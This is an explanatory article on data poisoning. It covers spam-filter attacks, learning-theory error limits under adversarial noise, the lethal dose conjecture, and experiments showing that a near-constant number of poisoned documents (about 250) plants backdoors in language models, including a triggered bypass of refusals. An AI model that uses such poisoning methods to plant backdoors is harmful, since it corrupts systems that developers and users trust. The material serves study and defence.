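# Is a model only as trustworthy as its training data? The argument that poisoned data yields a poisoned model

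## What does it mean to say that poisoned data yields a poisoned model?

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of a machine-learning model's training data to change how the model behaves. A model learns its behaviour from its data, so it seems that anyone who can corrupt the data can corrupt the model. Computer scientists have studied this danger since the spam filters of the early 2000s. It now also applies to the language models behind chatbots and software agents, which learn largely from text that strangers put on the web. How far the conclusion holds depends on the kind of corruption and on what one expects of the model.

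### How a model gets its behaviour from examples

An ordinary program follows rules that a programmer wrote. In machine learning, the programmer instead writes a training procedure that produces a model from examples. In supervised learning, the most common textbook form, each example has a label giving the right answer, and the procedure adjusts the model so that its answers match the labels as closely as possible.

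Spam filters do this with simple arithmetic. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, describes SpamBayes, a popular filter of the 2000s that scores each word by counting the messages that contain it in mail users have already sorted. If s is the share of spam messages that contain a word, and h is the share of legitimate messages that contain it, the word's raw score is s / (s + h). Suppose "meeting" occurs in 20 of 1,000 spam messages and in 180 of 1,000 legitimate ones. Its score is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.18) = 0.1, which makes a message containing it more likely to be classed as legitimate. SpamBayes combines the scores of the most informative words in a new message into one number between 0 and 1. By default it treats the message as legitimate up to 0.15, as spam above 0.9, and as "unsure" in between.

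Suppose somebody now sends this user 200 more spam messages that mention meetings, and the user correctly marks them as spam. The word then occurs in 220 of 1,200 spam messages, and its score rises to about 0.5. The program hasn't changed and every label is right, but the filter is now more likely to mark mail about meetings as spam.

Language models depend on examples in the same way, but on a far larger scale. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the training procedure adjusts billions of numbers inside the model so that it gets good at predicting many kinds of text. Later stages, together called post-training, turn the model into an assistant or agent.

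A training distribution is the source of a model's training examples, described as probabilities. For the spam filter, it specifies how likely each kind of message is to arrive and how likely each is to be spam. The usual theory of learning assumes that the inputs a model receives in use come from the same source as its training examples. That assumption fits clean data, meaning examples that nobody has tampered with, but not poison, meaning examples that an adversary has added or altered to change what the model learns.

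### Accidental errors and poison

Data that nobody has poisoned still contains mistakes, such as a wrong label picked by a tired worker or a field missing from a form. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, repeats a standard definition by which random error "balances out on the average", while bias distorts a result systematically. If all the photographs in a collection come from one orchard, adding more from that orchard will not remove the bias. Neither kind of error involves an attacker. For that reason, NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, which New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre publishes jointly with agencies of other countries, lists low-quality data separately from poisoning and notes that it is "not an intentional attack".

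An adversary chooses which data to corrupt. Suppose a program learns to sort photographs of fruit into apples and pears from 10,000 labeled photographs, 100 for each of 100 varieties. If 1% of the labels are wrong at random, a typical variety has one wrong label and 99 right ones. If training follows the majority label for each variety, the program still sorts them all correctly. An adversary who controls the same 1% can mislabel all 100 photographs of a single variety.

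The poison rate is the fraction of the data that is poisoned (here 1%), and the poison count is the number of poisoned examples (here 100). Learning theorists call the fraction of examples that an adversary controls the noise rate, η, and ask what happens if the adversary makes the worst possible choice.

### Three aims of poison

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies poisoning by what the adversary wants. The fruit sorter can serve as a toy example of each aim.

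Availability poisoning lowers a model's overall accuracy until the model is useless. If a prankster swaps the labels on much of the collection, the sorter confuses apples and pears everywhere. Anyone who measures its accuracy will usually notice.

Targeted poisoning changes the model's answer on one input or a few. To make the sorter call one prize-winning apple a pear, the prankster adds several pictures that closely resemble it, labelled "pear". The sorter still puts every other fruit in the right bin. Vassilev and colleagues note that this is easy when adversaries can set labels, so researchers mostly study the harder case, where someone else assigns the labels and the adversary controls only the examples.

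A backdoor is behaviour that a model learns from poisoned data and shows only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The prankster adds photographs of apples with a blue sticker and labels the photographs "pear". The model learns to associate the sticker with pears, so it sorts plain fruit correctly but puts stickered apples in the wrong bin. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. A backdoor attack takes two steps, since the adversary must poison the training data and someone must later present the trigger to the finished model.

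### Why average error does not measure trust

A model is trustworthy here if it does what its developers and users expect, including on rare inputs. The usual measure of quality is average error, the probability that the model is wrong on an input drawn from the clean distribution. A model can have near-zero average error and still be untrustworthy because of what it does on rare inputs.

Suppose one clean photograph in a million shows an apple with a blue sticker. A backdoored sorter that otherwise matches a clean one has an average error at most one millionth higher. A test on 10,000 clean photographs has about a 1% chance of including one that triggers the backdoor. If the adversary picks a sticker that never occurs in clean photographs, the average error does not change. But the adversary decides how often the sticker appears once the sorter is in use, so the backdoor can be triggered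 often even if the probability of triggering it in testing was zero.

Targeted poisoning raises the same difficulty without a trigger. Nelson and colleagues imagined a contractor who wants to stop a customer from seeing a rival's bid. If the customer receives 50,000 messages a year and the email filter wrongly blocks only that bid, its error rate is just 0.002%, even though the customer has lost an important message. In their tests, an attacker who knew a message's contents well could keep it out of the inbox 90% of the time.

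### The argument, step by step

The argument linking poisoned data to poisoned models does not depend on any particular algorithm. Its general form follows, using "learner", the theorists' word for a training procedure.

1. The learner has no information about the task except its training data.
2. An adversary can alter the data so that two different truths about the task produce the same data.
3. From the same data, a learner produces the same model or, if it uses chance, the same range of models with the same probabilities.
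4. So no learner can tell which truth holds, and any model it produces is wrong in at least one of the two cases.

For example, the collection contains 100 photographs of quinces, and the learner must discover which bin the grower always puts them in. If the grower's rule is "pear", the 100 clean photographs have that label, and the adversary adds 100 more quinces labelled "apple". If the rule is "apple", the two labels are swapped. Either way, the learner receives 200 quinces with evenly split labels and cannot tell which rule is the grower's, even with more computing power or full knowledge of the adversary's plan. Because quinces are rare, a wrong guess adds only about one percentage point to the average error, but the sorter then mislabels every quince.

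Backdoors fit the same pattern. A shop might want stickered apples in the pear bin, and its clean data would look exactly like the poisoned data of a shop with no such rule. The adversary may need very few examples, since the data has no correctly labeled photographs of stickered apples to contradict them. In a 2025 experiment by the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of every size tested.

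Premise 2 holds only if the adversary can access the training data and control enough of it. Access to web data can be cheap. Some large image collections are lists of web addresses, and whoever buys an expired address controls what later downloaders receive. NSA estimates that enough control for effective poisoning would cost roughly $1,000 in many cases and $60 in one. Even with access, the adversary may supply too little data to succeed. With 30 false quinces against 100 true ones, a learner that follows the majority gets the rule right, provided it can assume that the adversary supplied fewer than half of the examples. Learning theory expresses this balance as exact limits on error that depend on η.

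Premise 1 can also be challenged because a single quince photograph that the developer has personally checked would break the tie, as would any reliable knowledge built into the learner in advance. The argument therefore applies only to methods that have nothing but the suspect data to go on. It doesn't show that even these methods always fail, since a learner that guesses "pear" is right whenever the rule is "pear".

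### Three claims that people run together

The sentence "poisoned data yields a poisoned model" can mean any of these:

- Any poison ruins the model.
- A model can be at most as reliable as its data.
- No method that uses only the data can beat a certain limit.

The strongest claim is that any poison ruins the model. A single harmless dose refutes it, as in the case of the majority rule among the quinces. Whether a model is at most as reliable as its data depends on how reliability is measured. If reliability means the share of correct labels, the fruit sorter with 1% random errors is a counterexample, because it did better than its data. If it means good behaviour on every input, including those an adversary picked, the claim is much harder to dismiss. Only the claim about a limit follows from the numbered premises, and it does not cover methods that draw on outside information.

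### From "garbage in, garbage out" to security guidance

The oldest form of the idea concerns calculation. Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical computers, wrote in his 1864 memoirs that people had twice asked him whether his machine would give right answers if given wrong figures, and that he could not understand the confusion behind the question. The phrase "garbage in, garbage out" comes from the early computer age. A 1957 newspaper article about US Army mathematicians brought it to a wider public, and people usually credit it to George Fuechsel, a programmer at IBM. In a sum, each figure enters once and nothing checks it, so one wrong figure generally spoils the result. A model may learn from a hundred examples of the same thing, so the slogan does not fully apply to it.

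This claim has been tested on spam filters. By 2006 vendors were disputing whether spammers could poison filters that learn from word counts. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) observed that companies selling other kinds of filter called poisoning effective, while makers of the word-counting kind denied it. Much of the early evidence concerned evasion, in which a spammer adds innocent words to get a message past a filter that has already finished learning. In a 2004 experiment, however, Stern, Mason and Shepherd altered the training data itself by adding common English words to spam that the filter learned from. The share of messages marked as spam that really were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

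Graham-Cumming then tried his own method, flooding a filter with spam messages that each contained one random word. After 341,700 of these messages, the filter's detection of real spam had dropped from 99.80% to about 97%, so it missed 101 of 3,417 spam messages. It also became slightly better at recognising legitimate mail. He concluded that poisoning was real "but either impractical or defeatable", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that any poisoned data ruins a model.

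Two years later, Nelson and colleagues showed how much damage a better-chosen attack could do. After they added 101 poisoned messages to a training set of 10,000, a poison rate of about 1%, SpamBayes misjudged so much legitimate mail that most users would have had no reason to keep using it. As they point out, this rate somewhat understates the amount of poison, because the messages were enormous. At 2% of the mail, they contained more than six times as many words as all the other messages combined, so the poison rate is much higher when measured in words. Nelson and colleagues did not claim that poisoning always works, and one of the two defences they proposed substantially reduced the damage.

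Vassilev and colleagues date the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when the target was software that generates signatures for computer worms, but the 2004 spam experiment also fits their definition. Backdoor attacks followed in 2017, when Gu and colleagues trained image classifiers to react to a small patch in the picture. In the subtitle of *Poisoning Attacks against Machine Learning*, Oprea, Singhal and Vassilev (2022) ask whether machine learning can be trustworthy.

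Security agencies today mostly explain how poisoning works. Models "learn their decision logic from data", NSA writes, so an attacker who can manipulate the data can manipulate the logic. In the same guidance, NSA advises developers to add good data until it outnumbers the poison, provided the poisoned examples are few. That advice would be pointless if any poison ruined a model. The stronger claim, that a model is only as trustworthy as its data, appears in summaries of the guidance. BABL AI's *NSA, CISA, and Allies Release Joint Guidance on Securing Data for AI* attributes to it the warning that models are "only as trustworthy as the data they're trained on", and OR Manager (2025), a trade publication for hospital operating rooms, presents nearly the same words as the central message. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) and agencies from seven other countries revised their advice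 on AI supply chains in March 2026. In the edition NCSC-NZ published, they advise that prevention often works better than detection because poison is hard to find in large datasets.

Theorists make the claim about a limit. Vassilev and colleagues report an impossibility result for poison aimed at a whole group of similar inputs, as in the quince example. They add that widely used learning algorithms have no security proofs comparable to those in cryptography, and that developers adopt many defences because they appear to work in practice.

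## How much error does corrupted data force on any learner?

In the quince example, the adversary matched every correct label with a wrong one, so the learner had no way to choose between them. A theorem in learning theory generalizes this example by giving, for each noise rate η, the smallest average error that any learner can guarantee when an adversary controls that fraction of its data.

The theorem belongs to a framework called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. A PAC problem starts with a set of candidate rules, one of which is true. Inputs arrive at random, each with the label that the true rule gives it. The learner must use these examples to produce a predictor whose average error is below some target ε. An unlucky sample can mislead any learner, so the framework allows a small probability of failure, δ.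 The learner must meet this standard whichever candidate rule is true and however often each kind of input appears. For the fruit sorter, a candidate rule assigns every variety to a bin, and the input distribution describes how common each variety is.

### Malicious noise

Valiant's first version assumed that every label was correct. A year later, his *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions* (1985) allowed errors in the examples and raised the possibility that learning works only when errors are very rare. Kearns and Li's *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993) proved him right, at least when the errors come from an adversary.

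Under malicious noise at rate η, each training example is clean with probability 1 − η. Otherwise an adversary supplies it and may pick any input and any label. Kearns and Li assume the worst case, an adversary that has unlimited computing power and knows the true rule, the input distribution and the learner's internal state. The adversary's main limitation is that chance alone decides which places in the dataset it can tamper with, so it can add bad examples but can't seek out good ones and remove them.

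Real attackers can often choose which examples to corrupt. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, reserves "poisoning" for attackers who have a fixed budget and choose their targets, and calls corruption of random examples "noise". The theorem still holds for attackers who choose their targets, because they can also do any damage that is possible by corrupting random examples.

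### Two rules that produce the same data

Kearns and Li studied a learner that draws positive and negative examples from separate sources. Diochnos gives a version of their proof that uses a single source and needs only two kinds of input and two candidate rules.

Suppose an orchard grows only apples and quinces, and quinces make up a share ε of its fruit. Both candidate rules send apples to the apple bin. They disagree about quinces, which go to the pear bin under one rule and to the apple bin under the other. Whenever the adversary gets to supply an example, it is a quince with the wrong label. The training data then contains:

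- apples with the correct label, with probability (1 − η)(1 − ε)
- quinces with the correct label, with probability (1 − η)ε
- quinces with the wrong label, with probability η

Correct and wrong quince labels are equally common when (1 − η)ε = η, or ε = η / (1 − η). If the grower's rule is "pear", a share η of the data is then quinces labelled "pear" and another share η is quinces labelled "apple". The shares are the same if the rule is "apple", so the learner's data has the same distribution under both rules.

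At η = 10%, the formula gives ε = 0.1 / 0.9, or about 11.1%. Out of 1,000 training photographs, about 800 show apples, 100 show quinces labelled "pear" and 100 show quinces labelled "apple". A predictor that always gives quinces the same label mislabels them all under one of the two rules, for an average error of 11.1%. A learner might favour the right label when the rule is "pear", but it favours the wrong one just as often when the rule is "apple". So no learner whose predictor gives fixed answers can guarantee an average error below η / (1 − η).

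The earlier quince example fits the formula exactly. Adding 100 false photographs to 10,000 clean ones gives η = 100 / 10,100, so η / (1 − η) is 1%, which equals the share of quinces among the clean photographs.

Solving the same equation for η gives the limit on how much malicious noise a learner can withstand. A learner can guarantee an error below ε only if the noise rate is below ε / (1 + ε), which is about 9.1% for a target error of 10%. An adversary who controls more of the data than that can use the surplus for honest examples and repeat the attack.

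The proof works for any set of rules in which two rules agree on one input and disagree on another, and almost every useful set has such a pair. For example, one spam rule might block messages containing "free" and "prize", while a second also requires "click". Both block a message with all three words, but only the first blocks a message with just "free" and "prize". An adversary can therefore use that second message in place of the quince.

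### Why more data and more computing power do not help

A larger sample doesn't help the learner tell the two rules apart, because both generate it with the same probabilities. With a million photographs, the learner can estimate very precisely that the quince labels split evenly, but they split evenly under either rule. Extra computation doesn't help either, because the data contain no difference to find. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025), a survey of the field, states that the limit holds whatever the number of examples or the amount of computation time.

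Below the limit, more data does help, but the number of examples a learner needs rises steeply as the noise rate approaches it. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, by Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, shows that if the noise rate is Δ below ε / (1 + ε), the learner needs at least on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples. Here d is the VC dimension, which measures how rich the set of candidate rules is by the size of the largest group of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. For a target error of 10% and a gap of one percentage point, the term ε/Δ² is 1,000. If the gap shrinks to a tenth of a point, it is 100,000. Near the limit, correct quince labels outnumber wrong ones only slightly, so it takes many examples to tell that lead from luck.

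### Why simple error minimisation reaches the floor

The limit matters more because one of the simplest methods, empirical risk minimisation, reaches it. This method, error minimisation for short, picks the candidate rule that contradicts the fewest training examples.

Suppose ηN of N examples are poisoned. The true rule contradicts none of the clean examples, so it contradicts at most ηN. The winning rule, which contradicts the fewest examples, therefore also contradicts at most ηN. Even if all of those are clean, it is wrong on at most ηN of the (1 − η)N clean examples, a share of η / (1 − η). With enough examples, that share is close to the rule's average error on new inputs. This guarantee matches the floor, so no method whose predictor always gives the same answer to the same input can guarantee a lower error.

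The theorem thus also guarantees that, if ruin means a large average error, a little poisoned data cannot ruin this learner, whichever attack the adversary chooses. Kearns and Li observe that anyone who can reliably keep the rate of errors in the data small can hope to compensate for errors of any kind.

That guarantee concerns data, but a learner also has limited time. Finding the rule with the fewest contradictions can mean checking every rule in the set. Kearns and Li found fast algorithms that withstand the optimal amount of noise for some sets of rules, such as those that depend only on how many features an input has. For rules that require a particular list of features, they showed that finding a fast algorithm that gets close to the optimum with a rule of the same form is at least as hard as improving the known approximation methods for set cover, a classic optimisation problem. They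 also gave a general way to make any fast learner resistant to noise. According to Servedio, it tolerates a noise rate of roughly log(s)/s, where s is the number of clean examples the original learner needs. That rate can be far below the theoretical limit, so a learner that has to finish in reasonable time may have a minimum error above η / (1 − η).

### Randomised predictions halve the floor

A predictor can also randomise its answers. If the sorter tosses a fair coin for each quince, it mislabels about half of them whichever rule is true, so its average error at η = 10% falls from 11.1% to about 5.6%. A biased coin would do worse under one of the rules. A sorter that answers "pear" with probability p mislabels a share 1 − p of the quinces under one rule and p under the other, and one of these is more than half unless p = ½. The lowest error that randomised predictions can guarantee is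 therefore ½ · η / (1 − η).

The learner has to toss the coin each time it makes a prediction. If it tosses one coin during training and then calls every quince a pear, it still has a 50% chance of being wrong about all of them, and PAC learning requires a much smaller chance of failure.

For a long time nobody knew whether a realistic learner could reach the lower floor for every set of rules. In 1999 Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues reached it with a sample larger than the number of possible inputs, which no one could collect for photographs. With a sample of reasonable size, they reduced the error only to 6/7 of the old floor, or about 9.5% at η = 10%. In April 2026, Blanc's *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* answered the question with a learner that gets arbitrarily close to ½ · η / (1 − η) and needs a number of examples proportional to d.

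Blanc's learner searches for a predictor that meets one condition for every candidate rule. The predictor's expected number of mistakes on the examples that agree with the rule must be at most half the number of examples that contradict it. Every clean example agrees with the true rule, so only poisoned examples can contradict it. The predictor therefore makes at most ½ηN expected mistakes on the clean examples, half of what error minimisation guarantees. The learner needs neither the true rule nor η as input, because the condition covers every candidate.

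Suppose 100 quince photographs are labeled "pear" and 60 are labeled "apple". The test against the "pear" rule allows at most 30 expected mistakes on the 100, so the predictor may answer "apple" at most 30% of the time. The test against the "apple" rule allows at most 50 expected mistakes on the 60, so the predictor must answer "apple" at least one time in six. A learner that followed the majority would never answer "apple", and it would mislabel every quince if the 100 "pear" photographs were the poisoned ones.

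To find such a predictor, the algorithm keeps a weighted mixture of candidate rules. In each round it finds the rule whose test the current predictor fails by the widest margin and gives that rule more weight, stopping once no failure is larger than a small tolerance. For each prediction, with probability 16/19, the predictor draws seven rules at random from the mixture and follows their majority. Otherwise it draws one rule and follows that. Blanc proves that majority votes, or something like them, are necessary, because predictors that only mix the candidate rules cannot always reach the floor. Each search for the worst failure is an error-minimisation problem, so the method is fast whenever error minimisation is.

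Sometimes the learner doesn't need to toss coins at prediction time. If every quince photograph is different and each is very rare, it can toss one coin in advance for each possible photograph and fix the results. Blanc shows that the only obstacle is "heavy" inputs, meaning single inputs that recur often. Tossing coins lowers the average error, but the sorter still gets about half of the quinces wrong.

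Randomisation also explains a discrepancy in the literature. Diochnos, like Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, gives the largest noise rate compatible with an error below ε as ε / (1 + ε), while Servedio's survey gives 2ε / (1 + 2ε). Servedio's figure is the limit for randomised predictions, since it follows from solving ε = ½ · η / (1 − η) for the noise rate η. For a target error of 10%, the limit is about 16.7% with randomised predictions and 9.1% without them.

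### Nasty noise: an adversary who can also delete

Malicious noise does not remove any of the clean examples the learner would otherwise have seen. *PAC learning with nasty noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002) introduced a stronger adversary, who sees the whole clean dataset and then chooses about a fraction η of the examples to replace. On the web, someone who posts new pages mostly adds examples, as under malicious noise, but someone who buys an expired address from an image list can also remove an existing example.

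Letting the adversary delete correct examples nearly doubles the error floor. Suppose quinces make up 20% of the fruit and η is 10%. The adversary uses its whole allowance to relabel half the quinces, so their labels split evenly. A predictor with fixed answers then risks an average error of 20%, or 2η. A malicious adversary with the same η could create a tie only if quinces made up 11.1% of the fruit, because every correctly labelled quince stays in the data and the adversary must add a mislabelled one to match it.

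Error minimisation also reaches this floor. The rule it picks may be wrong on ηN of the surviving clean examples and on the ηN clean examples that the adversary removed, for an error of 2η. Blanc's randomised learner halves only the mistakes on the survivors, so its error is ½η + η = 1.5η, or 15% at η = 10%.

Blanc also proves that 1.5η is the best any learner can guarantee across all input distributions. Suppose quinces and medlars each make up 10% of the fruit, and hundreds of rare varieties share the rest. The adversary replaces nearly all the medlars with mislabelled quinces and mislabels the few medlars that remain. The quince labels now split evenly, so the learner can guess at random on quinces, which adds 5% to its error. The medlars, however, look like one more rare variety with consistent labels. Since any of the rare varieties might be the one the adversary suppressed, the learner's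 best option is to follow the labels on all of them. It then gets every medlar wrong, which adds another 10%.

If the learner knew the true frequency of each variety, it could detect that medlars were missing. It could then toss a coin for them as well, and its error would drop to 10%. Blanc proves that a learner who knows the input distribution can always reduce its error to about η, and that a clean sample of inputs, even without labels, provides enough knowledge to do so. The error cannot go lower, because an adversary who only relabels half of a variety does not change the frequencies. For the same reason, η is also the optimal error for randomised predictions when the adversary can change labels but not photographs. It is still unknown whether a fast algorithm can reach η against the full nasty adversary.

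Deletion can also hide the attack. Under malicious noise, a false label sits in the data beside the true one, and the contradiction reveals tampering. A nasty adversary can replace the true label with the false one. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that this difference matters little for learners that must run in reasonable time and handle any input distribution. They show how to convert a fast learner with error τ under malicious noise into one with error of about τ(1 − η) + η under nasty noise. Substituting ½ · η / (1 − η) for τ gives 1.5η again.

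If the learner has to handle only one fixed distribution, the gap between malicious and nasty noise can be arbitrarily large. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, Blanc and colleagues constructed tasks that a fast learner can learn despite a certain rate of malicious noise, while nasty noise at a thousandth of that rate keeps every fast learner close to random guessing. They can build such a task for any ratio, not just a thousandth. These tasks are artificial. The data contains a scrambled secret key, which the learner can repair when it sees which parts are in doubt, but not when it can't tell which parts the adversary changed.

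Nasty noise also undermines a common safeguard. A developer can make success more likely by training several models on separate parts of the data and using another part to pick the best. But an adversary who has seen the whole dataset can coordinate the corruption across all the parts, so a model that scores well on the held-out part may still be inaccurate. Blanc and colleagues prove that this standard procedure can fail under nasty noise, and they give a more careful one that works.

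The optimal errors for the two adversaries are as follows, with the figures for a noise rate of 1% alongside those for 10%.

| Adversary | Predictor | Lowest error a learner can guarantee | At η = 10% | At η = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Fixed answers | η / (1 − η) | 11.1% | 1.01% |
| Malicious | Randomised | ½ · η / (1 − η) | 5.6% | 0.51% |
| Nasty | Fixed answers | 2η | 20% | 2% |
| Nasty | Randomised | 1.5η | 15% | 1.5% |
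| Nasty, with a known input distribution | Randomised | η | 10% | 1% |

### Limits of the theorem

The theorem shows that for every learner there is some task on which the adversary can force this much error, which doesn't predict the error of any particular model. The proof uses a task chosen to suit the adversary, with an input distribution that Diochnos calls "pathological". Suppose instead that the only two candidate rules disagree on 30% of inputs. With malicious noise at 10%, correct labels for those inputs make up 27% of the data and wrong ones at most 10%, so a learner that follows the majority finds the true rule and makes no errors. The adversary would need to control about 23% of the data to create a tie. Random label flips, with no adversary choosing them, force no such minimum error as long as fewer than half the labels flip.

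The theorem concerns average error, which is a more serious limitation for anyone asking about trust. With 1% malicious noise and enough data, error minimisation still guarantees an average accuracy of almost 99%, which most users would call good. Kearns and Li point out that a learner may in effect ignore extremely unlikely inputs because they add negligible error, and an apple with a blue sticker is one of those inputs.

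The two-rule proof also holds when ε is tiny. If one photograph in a million shows a stickered apple, a noise rate of about one in a million is enough to split the labels on stickered apples evenly. That is about ten false photographs in a collection of ten million, and the sorter may then be wrong about every stickered apple. If the sticker never occurs in clean photographs, neither the floor nor the guarantee of error minimisation applies to stickered apples.

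## Why can a few poisoned examples among billions be enough?

The floor η / (1 − η) applies to a learner's average error over all inputs. An adversary targeting a single input has to outweigh only the clean examples relevant to that input, and there may be very few of them.

For example, if a collection of a million photographs includes 1,000 of quinces, an adversary can mislabel half of the quince photographs by changing 500 labels, or 0.05% of the total.

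### The lethal dose conjecture

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, proposed that a trade-off of this kind holds for learning tasks in general. For a given input, let n be the smallest number of clean examples the best learner needs to get it right with some fixed probability, such as 90%. The conjecture is that if the training set has N examples, no learner can ensure the right answer once an adversary can change on the order of N/n of them. "On the order of" leaves out a constant factor, so the true number might be half of N/n or several times N/n.

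The adversary in the conjecture knows the clean distribution and can both add and remove examples, much like the adversary behind nasty noise. It succeeds if it reduces the chance of a right answer to that of a random guess among the possible labels. The conjecture has to exclude learners that ignore their data, because a sorter that always answers "pear" is right about pears whatever anyone does to the photographs. Wang and colleagues therefore consider only learners whose answers depend on the data in a suitable way. In their simplest case, swapping two labels throughout the training set must swap them in the learner's answers too.

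For the quince, n is about 1,000, because a much smaller training set probably contains no quince. (A set of 1,000 photographs has a 63% chance of containing at least one.) With a million photographs, N/n is about 1,000. For an apple variety that makes up a fifth of the collection, n is around five and the lethal dose is around 200,000. The same dataset can be very hard to poison for one input and easy for another. Wang and colleagues give the example of handwritten digits, where a 1 is usually easier to learn than an 8 and should be harder to poison.

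Since n is defined for the best available learner, anything that lets a model learn from fewer examples should also let it tolerate more poisoned ones. For example, a learner that has already learned that quinces resemble pears may need no examples of quinces.

### Telling two sources apart

The main theoretical support for the conjecture comes from comparing two possible sources of data. In the quince example, suppose source U follows the "pear" rule and source V follows the "apple" rule. The total variation distance δ between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any single event. Here the event "a quince labelled pear" has probability 0.001 under U and zero under V, so δ = 0.001.

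Examples from U and V can always be drawn in pairs, one from each source, so that the two match with probability 1 − δ. Among n such pairs, the chance that at least one pair differs is at most nδ. A test for telling U from V can therefore give a particular verdict at most nδ more often under one source than under the other. With ten photographs, that advantage is at most one percentage point. A learner needs on the order of 1/δ examples, here 1,000 photographs, to gain a substantial advantage.

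The pairing also shows how many examples an adversary has to change. Wherever a pair differs, the adversary replaces the original example with its partner from V, so the altered dataset has exactly the same distribution as a clean dataset from V. On average this takes δN changes, or 1,000 when N = 1,000,000. A learner that answers correctly under V must now answer wrongly on the altered dataset, although 99.9% of the data is unchanged. The two calculations agree with the conjecture, since N/n = 1,000,000 / 1,000 is also 1,000.

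Wang and colleagues prove both of these facts for any pair of distributions, but together they do not prove the conjecture, because 1/δ is only a minimum for n. If the labels are noisy, the true number can be far larger. For example, if a collection consists entirely of quinces, and growers send 50.05% of them to the pear bin under U and 49.95% under V, the distance is still 0.001. But chance fluctuations hide such a small difference, so a learner needs about a million photographs to detect it with any confidence. On data like this, the formula makes poisoning look much easier than it is. With N at one million, N/n gives a lethal dose of about one photograph, but the adversary would have to relabel about 500.

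Wang and colleagues derive the predicted scaling in three idealised settings:

- The inputs fall into k perfectly separated groups, and the learner only has to find out which label belongs to which group. It needs on the order of k clean examples, and poisoning about 1/k of the data defeats it.
- There are m unrelated inputs, and the learner has to memorise a label for each. It needs on the order of m examples, and poisoning about 1/m of the data is enough.
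- Each of k classes is a round cloud of points with a normal distribution. The learner needs at least on the order of k/Δ examples, and poisoning about Δ/k of the data is enough. Here Δ is small when the input lies almost as close to the second-nearest cloud's centre as to the nearest one.

The lethal dose remains a conjecture for other tasks, including everything a language model does, and it is hard to apply. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out that n is usually unknown, and that the conjecture can be too pessimistic about adversaries who only add examples and want to raise the overall error. They tested the best known attacks of this type on simple linear classifiers, adding poison equal to 3% of the clean data. Error rose by more than 30 percentage points on a collection of emails but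 by less than four on some pairs of handwritten digits, even without defenses. They attribute much of the difference to how far apart the classes are, how much each class varies, and how extreme a poisoned example is allowed to be.

### 250 documents at every size

The lethal dose N/n grows in proportion to the dataset. If nothing else mattered, language models would become harder to poison as developers trained them on more text. Researchers had in effect assumed this in earlier pretraining experiments, where they gave the attacker a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on the share of poisoned documents or their number.

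Souly and colleagues trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They gave each model about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a standard recommendation for making the best use of a computing budget, so the largest trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the recommended amount, making eight combinations of model size and data. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset and trained each version three times, for 72 models in all.

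The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after the trigger. The test had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the outputs, a measure of how unpredictable text is. A perplexity increase of more than 50 with the trigger meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 at the end of training for every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

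The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard training set for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The 13-billion-parameter models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest ones, but the extra text gave them no visible protection. The backdoor also appeared at about the same stage of training in models of different sizes, especially in the runs with 500 poisoned documents.

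Gibberish is convenient to test because researchers can measure it in a model that has had only pretraining. But it is a crude behaviour, so Souly and colleagues tried a more specific one, in which the trigger makes the model switch from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a saved halfway point and varied the poison rate between 0.1% and 5%. The attack's success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also tried introducing the poison after 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 batches of clean training (a batch is the group of examples a model processes before each adjustment). Four fully poisoned batches were enough at all three points.

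When Souly and colleagues packed many poisoned examples into each batch, the model needed more of them in total to learn the backdoor. They suspect that learning it takes a certain number of separate adjustments, so examples crowded into one batch are partly wasted.

Fine-tuning, further training on a smaller and more specialised dataset, gave similar results. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. They also planted the language-switching backdoor in OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo through the company's fine-tuning service. The attack success rate passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. The learning rate, which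 sets how far each adjustment moves the model, mattered more than the amount of clean data. Cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

The word "near-constant" in the title reflects a slight rise in the number of poisoned examples needed as the fine-tuning dataset grows. In a formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to the Llama results, this number grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size, so going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples adds only three or four poisoned ones. They warn that other formulas might fit as well. For the Pythia runs, the best fit did not involve dataset size.

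Other work on fine-tuning supports this. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) describes a pattern across earlier studies in which a small number of poisoned examples, often less than 1% of the data, determines whether a backdoor takes hold.

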